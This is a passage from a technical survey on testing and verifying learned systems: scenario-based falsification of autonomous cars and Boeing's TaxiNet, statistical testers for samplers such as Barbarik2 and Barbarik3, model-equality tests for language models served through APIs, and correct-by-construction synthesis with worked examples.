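In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. The search varied the positions of the objects, the color of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It showed that the neural network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

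### TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centerline and which way it points. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes tests of TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. The Berkeley researchers did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at gaps in the data.

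Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. In most tests the plane started up to 8 meters away, so the team asked that it come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. If d(t) is the distance from the centerline after t seconds, the margin is

1.5 − (largest d(t) from second 10 to second 30)

A plane that strays at most 1.1 meters after second 10 has a margin of 0.4.

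The feature space had six dimensions: two for the plane's starting position and one each for its direction, the type of clouds, the amount of rain and the time of day. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the plane left the runway in 9.1 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, each percentage is within about 2 points of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, for the conditions that the Scenic program describes.

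The records of the runs pointed to three main causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 meters along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Its erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright. The team suspected the plane's shadow, which moves across the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

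They also repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

The team trained new networks on images from Scenic programs, using as many images as Boeing had used for the original:

| Network | Meets the requirement | Leaves the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
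| Trained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with more images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on evenly spread conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but not the problem at the crossing. The last network rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

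Adding failures to the training data did not reliably help. The team took the network trained on random conditions and continued its training with 20 percent more images. The success rate rose from 82 to 85 percent when the added images were ordinary ones, but fell to 73 percent when they were only of the crossing.

The retrained networks had an advantage in these tests because nearly the same Scenic programs produced the training images and the test runs. The improvement suggests the original training images had gaps, but it does not show how the new networks would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues say a failure rate of 14 percent is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

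### From the simulator to a test track

A failure in simulation may be caused by a flaw in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated tests with tests of a real car at a site in Concord, California. They built a digital copy of the site and ran the same open-source driving software, Apollo, in both. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. In the real tests, the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorized platform.

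The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centers of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 meters apart. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests violated this rule.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment for the track tests and another half day for about 25 runs, so the team chose only seven tests: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed under conditions close to a failure, and two that had passed and whose neighboring tests had also passed. In 8 track runs of the tests that had failed in simulation, the real car broke the rule 5 times and once hit the dummy. In 15 runs of the other tests, it broke the rule once.

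If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, at least 5 of the 6 violations would fall among those 8 runs less than 1 percent of the time. That calculation assumes repeated runs of the same test are independent, which they may not be. Still, the simulation seems to have been a good guide to which tests were worth running on the track.

Simulation was a poor guide to individual track runs. In one test, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 meters. In another, five track runs under the same settings gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 meters. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, but repeated simulations with identical settings also differed.

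Fremont and colleagues replayed four track runs in the simulator and computed the worst deviation between the car's real and simulated paths. This deviation averaged between 5 and 11, in units that combine meters and seconds. If the real car can be 5 meters from its simulated position, even the largest minimum distance in the seven simulated tests, 5.95 meters, does not guarantee that the real car keeps the required 2.5 meters. They conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car.

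Another way to check a simulated failure is to look for the same situation in real recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds labeled recordings that match a Scenic program. The tester can then run the system on the real sensor data and see whether it still fails. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) addresses the same problem for data recorded over time. Using existing recordings is much cheaper than a track test, but they are least likely to include the rare situations that a search in simulation is good at finding.

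### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not prove that there are none. If the sampler draws conditions at random from the distribution in the Scenic program, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate. The rule does not apply to a sampler that steers toward low margins, because its runs no longer follow that distribution. Such a sampler finds failures faster, but when it finds none, the tester cannot say how rare they are. It may also have concentrated its runs in one low-margin area and missed a failure elsewhere.

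The search also can't find failures that depend on anything outside the feature space. The six features in the TaxiNet study covered one runway in daylight, so the tests could not show how TaxiNet would behave at night. The simulator, X-Plane, also seemed to draw rain only above a setting of about 25 percent, so the team left out lighter rain.

### Scenic and VerifAI since 2025

Language models now help write the scenarios. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at writing scenario programs for driving simulators. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft Scenic programs from collision reports published by California. Each draft took about 30 seconds and usually needed only small manual corrections. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents an alternative to Scenic based on answer set programming, in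 which users state rules and a solver looks for scenarios that satisfy them.

ScenicRules combines 27 of these near-accidents with 200 common traffic scenarios and 19 driving rules. The rules can conflict, as when a car has to leave its lane to avoid a cyclist, so they have an order of priority. Breaking a rule that has m lower-priority rules adds 2ᵐ penalty points, which is more than the total for breaking all m of those rules.

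Chang and colleagues asked people which of two drives was better and compared their judgments with a version of this ranking. The ranking matched their judgments in about 81 percent of cases, close to the roughly 84 percent in which a typical individual agrees with the group.

They then tested a simple rule-based driver and a learned one, with 30 simulations per scenario. Between 77 and 99 percent of simulations broke at least one rule, depending on the driver and the type of scenario. A simulation counted as a failure even if the driver broke only a rule about staying centered in the lane, so a high percentage does not necessarily mean dangerous driving. The percentages also don't estimate how often the drivers fail in ordinary traffic, because VerifAI steered the simulations toward failures.

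*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) extends VerifAI from finding failures to estimating probabilities. Testers normally have to simulate every new route from start to finish. The method instead simulates a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately, and combines the results into estimates for whole routes. A car may enter an intersection faster after a straight road than in the separate simulation, so the method gives more weight to runs that start the way the previous segment ended. *ScenicProver* (2025) also verifies learned systems part by part.

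With 1,000 runs per segment, the method estimated probabilities for 28 combinations of route and requirement. Most estimates were close to those from 1,000 simulations of the whole route, but in the worst case the method gave 43 percent and the full simulations gave 31 percent. The error arose because cars in the separate simulations started differently from cars arriving from another segment.

The main benefit is that the same runs can be reused for many routes. With 15 minutes for each method, the combined estimates were off by 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 3.9 points for full simulations. When both methods got the same total computing time for a route, they did equally well. These errors are relative to each method's own estimate from the first experiment, which used 1,000 runs per segment or route, so they leave out any lasting bias like the one in the worst case. The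 combined estimates also have no (ε, δ) guarantee, because the method estimates the weights from the data.

Other researchers are trying to prove properties of taxiing systems instead of searching for failures. This is difficult because nobody has a formula for every image the camera might record. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, one set of problems replaces the camera with a neural network that generates runway images. Joining this network to the controller produces a single network with only four inputs, two for the state of the plane and two for other variation in the image. A yes-or-no verifier can then check whether the steering stays close to that of a simpler model.

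*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies the network's output instead. It divides TaxiNet's position estimates into five ranges and its direction estimates into three, which leaves 15 combinations to analyze.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a smaller version of TaxiNet over time, with a learned model in place of the camera. A plane that starts anywhere within 10 meters and 10 degrees of the centerline must stay within 10 meters of it for 16 seconds. A proof would cover every start in that range, which no number of simulated runs can do. But it would hold only for the images the learned model produces, and a real camera may record others.

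## Testing whether a sampler draws from the right distribution

A control improviser picks a group of traffic scenarios and calls a sampler to draw one at random. If the sampler favors some scenarios over others, the improviser can break its probability limits even though every scenario it produces obeys the rules. The Meel Group's project page *Barbarik* explains why such faults are hard to find. One wrong output proves that an ordinary program has a bug, but one sample usually proves nothing about a sampler, because an unlikely item may have come up by chance.

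Constrained sampling means drawing solutions of a logical formula with probability proportional to given weights. In the toy triage example, 10 percent of patients have low oxygen and 20 percent have a racing pulse, independently of each other. A nurse reports that a patient has at least one of them. The formula "L or P" then has three solutions:

- low oxygen alone, with weight 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08
- racing pulse alone, with weight 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18
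- both, with weight 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02

The weights add up to 0.28, so an ideal sampler returns "racing pulse alone" 64 percent of the time (0.18/0.28), "low oxygen alone" 29 percent and "both" 7 percent. Statisticians call these posterior probabilities because they account for the nurse's report. Machine-learning programs use samplers for such inferences when there are too many solutions to list. Software and chip testers use samplers to generate varied inputs that follow a set of rules.

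### Why fast samplers come without proofs

The most common technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes a random walk, moving at each step from one solution to a similar one. After enough steps, the walk's position follows the right distribution almost exactly. But Meel and colleagues note that for most distributions of practical interest, nobody can design a walk that comes this close in a reasonable time. Programmers therefore stop the walk early or add shortcuts, and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

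Some samplers provably stay close to the right distribution, but they are slow. Meel and colleagues tried three samplers on 72 formulas. wUniGen, which has this guarantee, could sample from only 35, while wSTS and wQuicksampler, which lack this guarantee, could sample from all 72.

### Why a histogram fails

The obvious test is to draw many samples, count how often each solution appears, and compare the counts with the right probabilities. This works for the three solutions in the nurse example, but formulas in this field often have more than 2⁷⁰ solutions (about 10²¹), which is too many for this test.

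Suppose a tester draws a million samples from a perfect uniform sampler for such a formula. The chance that any solution appears twice is less than one in a billion, so the histogram consists of a million bars of height one. A broken sampler that can reach only a thousandth of the solutions will almost certainly produce a million different solutions too, so its histogram will look the same.

Even the best analysis of samples alone needs on the order of √N of them to check that a sampler with N possible outcomes is uniform, which is 34 billion for N = 2⁷⁰. Checking whether two unknown samplers have the same distribution takes on the order of N^(2/3), or about 10¹⁴. Developers usually use far fewer samples, so their estimates lack the required confidence. Meel and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which such a measure made two samplers look indistinguishable, although the study warned that the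 measure was unsound. A later test, Barbarik, told samplers of this kind apart.

### Close, far and in between

Let p(x) be the probability with which an ideal sampler returns the solution x, and q(x) the probability with which the tested sampler does. The tested sampler is ε-close if

(1 − ε) · p(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · p(x)

for every solution of every formula. It is η-far on a given formula if

sum over all solutions x of |p(x) − q(x)| ≥ η

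This sum is twice the total variation distance, so it can be as large as 2. An (ε, η, δ) tester accepts a close sampler and rejects a far one, each with probability at least 1 − δ. It may accept or reject a sampler that is neither close nor far.

Closeness is the stricter notion, since a single solution with the wrong probability violates it. Meel and colleagues chose it because existing proofs about samplers establish it. They use the weaker notion of farness to be forgiving toward samplers without proofs.

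### Barbarik2

Theorists found a way around the large number of outcomes by letting the tester restrict the sampler to a subset of its choice, which they call conditional sampling. If the subset has only two members, the sampler becomes a biased coin, and a few thousand flips show the bias however many other solutions there are. Chakraborty and Meel used this idea in 2019 for Barbarik, which tests whether a sampler is uniform. Barbarik2, the subject of *On Testing of Samplers*, also handles unequal weights. Each round has five steps:

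1. Draw a solution x from the tested sampler and a solution y from an ideal sampler. If they are the same, go on to the next round.
2. Compute r, the weight of x divided by the weight of y. An ideal sampler restricted to these two solutions would return x in a share r/(1 + r) of draws.
3. Build a new formula that only x and y satisfy.
4. Draw N samples from the tested sampler for the new formula, and compute the share that equal x.
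5. Reject the sampler if this share is above a threshold.

Barbarik2 accepts the sampler if it passes every round. Barbarik2 draws one solution from the tested sampler and one from the ideal sampler because bias shows most clearly in a pair where the tested sampler returns one solution too often and the other too rarely. The tested sampler tends to supply the first kind, and the ideal sampler will sometimes supply the second.

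If the formula in step 3 had only x and y as solutions, some samplers could pass every round however badly they did on large formulas. A sampler might, for example, list all the solutions whenever there are only a few and then choose among them fairly. Barbarik2 therefore adds 12 new variables and a condition on them that has 4,095 solutions. The new formula has 2 · 4,095 = 8,190 solutions, each of which matches x or y on the original variables.

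The condition on the new variables is a chain formula, a short formula with an exact, chosen number of solutions. For 11 solutions on four variables, write 11 in binary as 1011. Going from left to right, put "or" after a variable if its digit is 1 and "and" if it is 0, and ignore the last digit:

a₁ or (a₂ and (a₃ or a₄))

If a₁ is true, the other three variables can take any values, which gives 8 solutions. If a₁ is false, a₂ and at least one of a₃ and a₄ must be true, which gives 3 more.

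Chain formulas can also turn a uniform sampler into a weighted one. To give a variable V a weight of 11/16, one requires V to be true exactly when the chain formula holds. Each solution with V true then has 11 versions and each solution with V false has 5, so a uniform sampler is 11/5 times as likely to draw a given solution with V true as one with V false. Meel and colleagues built all three of their test subjects this way, which explains the "w" in the names. They prove that if the original sampler is close to uniform, the weighted one is close to its target distribution. But a sampler far from uniform does not necessarily yield a weighted one far from its target, so testing the original sampler for uniformity is not enough.

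### The published setting, worked out

Meel and colleagues set ε to 0.1, η to 1.6 and δ to 0.2. Suppose x and y have equal weights, so that r = 1 and an ideal sampler returns x half the time. The threshold lies midway between two shares, L and H:

lo = (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) = 1.22, and L = r · lo/(1 + r · lo) = 0.55

hi = 1 + (η + 6ε)/4 = 1.55, and H = r · hi/(1 + r · hi) = 0.608

A close sampler returns x in at most 55 percent of draws. A sampler that favors x over y by a factor of at least 1.55 returns it in at least 60.8 percent. Barbarik2 rejects if the observed share is above 57.9 percent. With t as the number of rounds, each round takes

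N = 8 · ln(t/δ) · H/(H − L)²

samples, which is about 6,200 for t = 14.

The number of rounds needed depends on how often a round exposes a far sampler. If the sampler's distance is 1.6, it returns some solutions too often, and their probabilities exceed the right ones by 0.8 in total. Solutions overrepresented by a factor of at most 1.55 account for at most 0.55 of this excess. The remaining 0.25 must come from more strongly favored solutions, so the tested sampler returns one of these with probability at least 0.25. By similar reasoning, there is a probability of at least 0.8 that the ideal sampler returns a solution the tested sampler does not favor. A round therefore produces a revealing pair with probability at least 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2. The proof allows a 1 in 5 chance that the samples in step 4 miss the bias, so the chance of rejection is at least 16 percent per round.

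The pseudocode in the preprint by Meel and colleagues multiplies two logarithms to get the number of rounds. With these settings, the result is 0.28, which would mean a single round. The conference version by Meel and colleagues has the correct formula:

t = ln(1/δ) / ln(10/(10 − η(η − 6ε)))

This gives 9.2, so ten rounds are enough, but both versions of the paper report using 14 in the experiments. Computing the upper logarithm in base 2 and the lower one in base e gives 13.3, which rounds up to 14, so the developers may have mixed the two bases. The mistake, if it is one, does no harm, since the extra rounds raise the chance of catching a far sampler from about 83 to 91 percent.

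Fourteen rounds of 6,200 samples come to about 86,000. The reported sample counts for wUniGen, which passed every round, range from 75,555 to roughly 100,000. Ten rounds would have taken about 57,000, so the experiments probably used 14.

A round can require many more samples when the weights are unequal, about 141,000 if x has ten times the weight of y. The worst case depends on the tilt, which is the largest weight of any solution divided by the smallest. The tilt is 0.18/0.02 = 9 in the nurse example, but it reached 4 · 10¹¹ for one formula in the experiments. The theoretical maximum for that formula was 6 · 10²⁷ samples. In practice, Barbarik2 rejected wSTS on it after 14,012 samples and wQuicksampler after 4,627, because it stops at the first failed round and rarely draws the pairs with the most unequal weights.

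### Results on 72 formulas

| Sampler | Proof of closeness | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | Yes | 35 | 0 | 37 (could not sample) |
| wSTS | No | 7 | 62 | 3 (test timed out) |
| wQuicksampler | No | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Barbarik2 rejects a close sampler with probability at most 0.2, so we would expect at most about 14 rejections in 72 tests of such a sampler. Chance can't explain 62 or 68.

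Meel and colleagues also estimated how long an older test that uses only plain samples would have taken. By their estimate, Barbarik2 was faster by an average factor of 58 for wUniGen, 10⁵ for wSTS and 10²⁰ for wQuicksampler. The last average is so high mainly because of three formulas with an enormous number of solutions, for which the speedup exceeds 10³⁵². Without those three, it would be close to 10⁶. For wUniGen, the older test would have been faster than Barbarik2 on at least seven formulas with few solutions.

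### What a verdict establishes

The proof that Barbarik2 accepts close samplers does not depend on how the sampler works, so a rejection is good evidence that the sampler is not close. But closeness must hold for every formula, including the artificial ones that Barbarik2 builds. A rejected sampler may therefore fail on those formulas but not on the one the user cares about.

Acceptance is weaker evidence than rejection, because the proof that Barbarik2 rejects samplers far from the target distribution assumes subquery consistency. A sampler is subquery consistent if restricting the formula to two of its solutions does not change how often the sampler returns one relative to the other. For example, if it returns x three times as often as y on the original formula, it must also do so on the restricted one.

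A reviewer of the paper by Meel and colleagues doubted that MCMC has this property. MCMC and simulated annealing, a related method, search locally, so they may do well on a large set of solutions but get stuck when only a few isolated ones remain. Early drafts called the property "non-adversarial", but two reviewers objected that samplers can violate it without being designed to cheat. The current name came from the reviewers. The program committee's summary adds that the method as presented does not apply to the samplers that machine-learning researchers typically use for approximate inference. The paper's introduction gives those samplers as motivation.

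Nobody knows how to test for subquery consistency. Meel and colleagues argue that it is a reasonable assumption because Barbarik2 rejects samplers that lack proofs, which they call "weak evidence" in one passage and "strong evidence" in another. "Weak" seems right, because Barbarik2 would also reject a sampler that is not subquery consistent, such as one that does well on the original formula but badly on the restricted one.

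An η of 1.6 is also a lax standard. It corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.8, and a sampler that never returns 79 percent of the solutions but draws uniformly from the rest stays just below that. Barbarik2 often does better than its guarantee. Suppose a subquery-consistent sampler draws uniformly but misses half of the solutions. In each round, the ideal sampler has a 50 percent chance of drawing a missing solution. If it does, the tested sampler returns x every time and fails. The tested sampler would almost certainly fail within 14 rounds. But if it misses only 5 percent of the solutions, it passes with a probability of 0.95¹⁴, or 49 percent. This could be serious for a software tester, because the missing 5 percent may include the input that triggers the bug.

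The test also needs an ideal sampler. Meel and colleagues used WAPS, an exact sampler that is much slower than wSTS and wQuicksampler. Its speed matters little because Barbarik2 draws only 14 solutions from it. But a sampler can't be tested this way on formulas too large for WAPS, and those are the formulas for which people most need a fast sampler. They can only test the sampler on smaller formulas and hope that it behaves similarly on larger ones.

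### A sampler designed to pass

Developers can use these tests to improve their samplers. *Designing Samplers is Easy* (2021) did this with Barbarik, the version for uniform samplers. It introduced CMSGen, a fast sampler with no proof of uniformity, which Barbarik accepted on every formula in the experiments.

The same four researchers, Mate Soos, Priyanka Golia, Sourav Chakraborty and Kuldeep Meel, then presented a stricter test, ScalBarbarik, in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (2022). ScalBarbarik can make the restricted formulas harder to solve, and it did not accept CMSGen as close to uniform. A sampler tuned to one test may do well only on the kind of formula that test builds, so developers should check it with a test they did not use during development.

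### Barbarik3

The tilt can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and so can the number of samples that Barbarik2 needs. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2022) presents Barbarik3, whose sample count grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

Barbarik3 sorts the solutions into buckets by their ideal probability. One bucket holds solutions with a probability between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. It first compares how often the tested sampler and the ideal one draw from each bucket. This takes relatively few samples, because a formula with 24 variables has up to 16.8 million solutions but only 32 buckets. If the frequencies differ too much, Barbarik3 rejects the sampler. Otherwise it compares pairs of solutions as Barbarik2 does, but only pairs from the same bucket. The ideal probabilities in such a pair differ by at most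 a factor of two, so no comparison needs very many samples.

Pote and Meel tested wSTS on 87 formulas from practical applications, with a limit of 100 million samples. Barbarik3 reached a verdict on all 87 and Barbarik2 on only 16. On a set of 39 artificial formulas, Barbarik3 needed on average about 450 times fewer samples than Barbarik2 for wSTS and 10 times fewer for a newer version of wUniGen. On one formula with 21 variables, however, Barbarik2 rejected wSTS after 2,817 samples, while Barbarik3 needed 58,000.

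The main results list 15 of the 87 formulas, and Barbarik3 rejected wSTS on all of them. By Pote and Meel's equations, comparing buckets takes about 1,975 samples per bucket, and there are eight more buckets than variables. The resulting total is within a thousand of the reported sample count for each of the 15 formulas, so the rejections probably all came from this first stage. If so, they do not depend on subquery consistency, because the first stage never restricts the sampler to two solutions.

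A rejection also doesn't show that a sampler's distance is anywhere near η. Pote and Meel set η to a total variation distance of 0.9, an even laxer standard than in the earlier experiments, but the first stage rejects if the measured distance between bucket frequencies is above 0.07.

On one formula with seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted wSTS after 24 million samples, but Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. One of the tests may have made an error, since each is allowed to be wrong 20 percent of the time. Or wSTS may be neither close to the target distribution nor far from it on this formula, in which case the tests' guarantees permit either verdict. A histogram would have been more informative here, because seven variables allow at most 128 solutions, and 30,000 samples are enough to measure how often each one comes up.

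Barbarik3 also requires ε to be less than η/11.6, while Barbarik2 only requires it to be less than η/3, so a user of Barbarik3 has to leave a wider gap between the thresholds for close and far. Barbarik3 needs the exact ideal probability of each sampled solution, whereas Barbarik2 needs only the ratio of two weights. WAPS can supply these probabilities, but only for formulas it can handle.

### Measuring the distance

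A number would avoid the gap between close and far. If a program can compute the probability of any given item under both distributions, P and Q, there is a simple way to get one. The total variation distance equals

average over items x drawn from P of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

because weighting each term by P(x) turns it into max(0, P(x) − Q(x)), and these differences add up to half the total absolute difference. In the nurse example, let P be the right distribution and Q a sampler that returns each of the three solutions a third of the time. Only "racing pulse alone" has a higher probability under P than under Q, so the distance is 0.64 · (1 − 0.33/0.64) = 0.31.

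Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 18,445 draws, the same number used to measure the triage model's failure rate to within one percentage point, we can measure this distance to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. The number of draws needed is the same whether there are three solutions or 2⁷⁰.

Pote and Meel's earlier tool Teq, from *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (2021), uses this approach. Probabilistic circuits are networks of sums and products that represent a distribution in a form that often lets computers calculate probabilities quickly. Teq also works if it can only approximate the probabilities. It gave the correct verdict on all 475 pairs of circuits in the experiments, each within an hour. It never has to restrict a sampler to two solutions, so it does not need subquery consistency.

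Most samplers, however, return items without their probabilities. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2024), by Rishiraj Bhattacharyya, Sourav Chakraborty and colleagues, estimates the missing probabilities one choice at a time. Suppose a sampler produces random schedules for tasks, some of which must come before others. The probability of a schedule is the probability of its first task, times the probability of its second task given the first, and so on. Once the first task is fixed, the rest is a smaller scheduling problem, so the tester can run the same sampler on it and count how often each task comes next. Problems that shrink this way are called self-reducible. The method assumes that the sampler treats the smaller problems consistently with the original one.

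For n yes-or-no choices and a permitted error of ζ, the number of samples needed is on the order of n²/ζ⁴, which is 100 million for n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, before any constant factors. If the tester knows neither distribution and can only draw from both, the best method in *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Gunjan Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2025) needs on the order of n³/ζ⁵ samples, or 100 billion for the same values. This is far better than the exponential number required with plain samples, but it is too slow for routine use.

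*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) restricts the sampler to an interval instead of a pair. This suits inverse transform samplers, which draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return the first item at which the running total of probabilities reaches that number. If items 10 to 20 cover the range from 0.3 to 0.5, a tester who controls the random number can restrict the sampler to those items by drawing the number from that range. The sampler runs as usual, so there is little reason to doubt its consistency.

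The method also works for distributions with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the number of patients who arrive in an hour when the model sets no upper limit. Its developers believe it is the first efficient test for such samplers. For measuring distances, the number of samples depends on the distributions, so easy cases need fewer samples than the worst case.

### Language models behind a service

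A language model is a sampler too, since it picks each token at random. Many people use openly published models through a company's servers. The company may round the model's parameters more coarsely to save money, or alter the model in other ways without telling its customers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin study how a customer could detect such changes.

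They collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy of the model, and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The number of possible answers is astronomical, so a histogram of whole answers would again be useless. Their best test instead compares answers position by position. If m(A, B) is the average number of positions at which a random answer from A has the same symbol as a random answer from B, the test computes

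m(service, service) + m(reference, reference) − 2 · m(service, reference)

for each prompt. The result is 0, apart from chance, if the two distributions are the same. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration about 77 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 of them gave answers from a different distribution than the model Meta had released.

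The test needs so few samples because it looks only for differences in how often each symbol appears at each position. Suppose the service answers a prompt with AB or BA, each half the time, and the reference answers with AA or BB, each half the time. They never give the same answer, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. But in each position, both give A half the time and B half the time, so the formula yields 1 + 1 − 2 · 1 = 0. Careless changes to a model are unlikely to preserve the frequencies at every position, so this weakness matters mostly if the company is trying to deceive its customers.

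The guarantee also differs from Barbarik2's. Gao and colleagues limit the chance of falsely accusing a service that runs the right model, but passing their test does not bound the distance. Their test also flags harmless differences, so when a service fails, the customer would have to compare the quality of the answers to find out whether they became worse or better.

A company that wants to avoid detection can switch models on only some requests. If it sends 20 percent of them to a cheaper model, every difference in the frequencies shrinks to a fifth. The test's result depends on the squares of those differences, so it shrinks to a twenty-fifth, and a customer would need roughly 25 times as many samples to notice. Will Cai, Dawn Song and colleagues tested random substitution and other evasions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), and found that tests based only on the text of the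 answers often fail against them. Tests that also use the token probabilities are more powerful, but many services do not reveal those probabilities.

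## Correct-by-construction design

The developers of CMSGen used a test to improve their sampler while building it. Correct-by-construction design goes further, because every design step preserves a stated property. If the steps are sound, the finished system has that property. Seshia and colleagues list five challenges and call developing such a process for AI "perhaps the toughest challenge of all."

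When a finished system fails verification, engineers have a counterexample but no working system. A correct-by-construction process either produces a system that meets the specification or produces nothing. Code reviews and coding standards, by contrast, make mistakes rarer but do not establish that any particular property holds.

The correct-by-construction approach has roots in chip design. Engineers describe how data move between a chip's registers in each clock cycle, and software translates this description into logic gates. Engineers check each translation, so they do not have to verify millions of gates from scratch at the end.

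Correct-by-construction design also grew out of reactive synthesis, which turns a formula in temporal logic into a program that responds to its surroundings. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a landmark paper on it in 1989. Suppose two computers share a printer, and the specification is "never serve both at once, and eventually serve every request." A synthesis tool could produce a program that alternates between the two. It can also prove when no program can meet a specification, such as one that requires the printer to start a second before each request arrives.

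The computing time for synthesis can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) notes that some synthesis tools for robots therefore plan only a short distance ahead.

### A learner and a source of counterexamples

Formal inductive synthesis builds a program from examples and requires it to satisfy a formal specification. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, which tolerates some errors and has no formal specification. The most common method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate, and an oracle, usually a verification tool, searches for an input on which the candidate violates the specification. The learner then looks for a new candidate that handles all the counterexamples found so far.

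Take a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs: low oxygen, a racing pulse and fever. Each sign has a weight of 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier marks a patient urgent if the weights of the signs present add up to at least 2. The specification is that a patient is urgent if oxygen is low, or if both other signs are present, and not otherwise. There are 27 possible classifiers. A learner that tries them in numerical order, skipping those that fail on a known counterexample, proceeds as follows:

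| Weights (oxygen, pulse, fever) | Counterexample | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Low oxygen alone | Oxygen needs a weight of 2 |
| 2, 0, 0 | Racing pulse and fever | Their weights must add up to at least 2 |
| 2, 0, 2 | Fever alone | Fever needs a weight below 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | None | The classifier meets the specification |

Three counterexamples were enough to find the right classifier among 27. If the specification had also required that a patient with all three signs not be urgent, the learner would have run out of candidates. That would have proved that no classifier of this form meets the specification.

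The loop always ends when there are finitely many candidates, but it may not when there are infinitely many. Suppose the rule is "urgent if oxygen is below t", where t can be any number and the correct value is 90. If the oracle returns 89, then 89.5, then 89.75, and so on, and the learner raises t only slightly above each counterexample, t may never reach 90.

Jha and Seshia also study how the choice of counterexamples affects what a learner can find. A learner that can remember every example is no more powerful when it always receives the smallest counterexample than when it receives arbitrary ones. For finite classes, they show that the learner needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, a learning-theory measure of how many well-chosen examples it takes to single out one candidate.

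Neural networks fit this method less well because training does not guarantee that the network handles every training example correctly. One of the TaxiNet networks, for instance, did worse overall after further training on images of the runway crossing.

The method is more promising for small control systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. This function assigns each state of the system a number that is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the verifier has to prove

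V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target

For example, if each step halves the distance x to the target, V(x) = x² works, because V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. When the verifier finds a state where V does not fall, training continues with that state as an additional example.

A successful proof covers the system's behavior over time, not just a single output of the network. But the verifier checks only a limited range of states, so the proof applies only to starting points from which the system cannot leave that range. The proof also depends on g describing the real machine correctly.

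### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary training minimizes a quantity called the loss, which it computes on each example as it is. Certified training changes this quantity by also estimating the worst loss that any small change to the example could cause.

Computing the worst case exactly is as hard as verification, so developers bound it from both sides. Suppose a classifier's score for the right label of an image is 2 points above its score for the other label. An attack program finds an altered image with a lead of only 0.5. Interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each layer of the network, shows only that the lead cannot fall below −1. With the standard loss for two labels, ln(1 + exp(−lead)), the worst-case loss lies between

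ln(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.47 and ln(1 + exp(1)) = 1.31

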